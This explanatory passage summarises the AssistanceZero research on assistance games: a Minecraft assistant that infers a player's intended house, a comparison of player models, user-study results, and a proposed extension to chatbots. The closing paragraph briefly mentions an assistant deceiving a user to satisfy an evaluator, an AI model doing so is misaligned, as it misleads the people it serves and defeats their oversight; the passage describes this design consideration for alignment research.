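Cooperative IRL, also known as the assistance game, has returned on a larger scale too. Earlier experiments used small grids and around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human player knows which house to build, and the assistant has to infer it from what the player does. Both players gain 1 point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point when either does so incorrectly.

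An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from planning. They trained a neural network to predict the house and the player's next moves, and a search procedure used those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess.

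The assistant also needed simulated players to train with, so the researchers had to choose a planner. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with the recordings. The prediction error in the table measures how badly a model predicted people's moves when they built alone.

| Model of the player | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
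|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only maximized reward were much better at building than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation models predicted people best, but their small errors accumulated and left them less skilled than people. A model combining the two methods was about as skilled as a person and predicted people nearly as well as imitation did, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

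In simulation, that assistant built about 26 per cent of each house and cut the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3 per cent and barely reduced the player's actions. In a later test, people built the same house alone and with different helpers. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant could also learn from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block, it removed others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF assistant, partly because evaluators would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

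The result shows that computers can solve much larger assistance games than sceptics had thought practical, but it depends a good deal on a condition that is hard to meet elsewhere. The researchers gave the recorded players a blueprint, so the researchers knew the true goal behind every move and could see which blocks were mistakes. The players also had no craving to build something else. Knowing the rewards made it possible to learn the planner, as in the simulations by Shah and colleagues and by Schwarzer and colleagues.

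Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But it would learn how people pursue their goals from the simulated user. If that user behaves more rationally than real people do, the assistant will learn to interpret people's mistakes as things they wanted.
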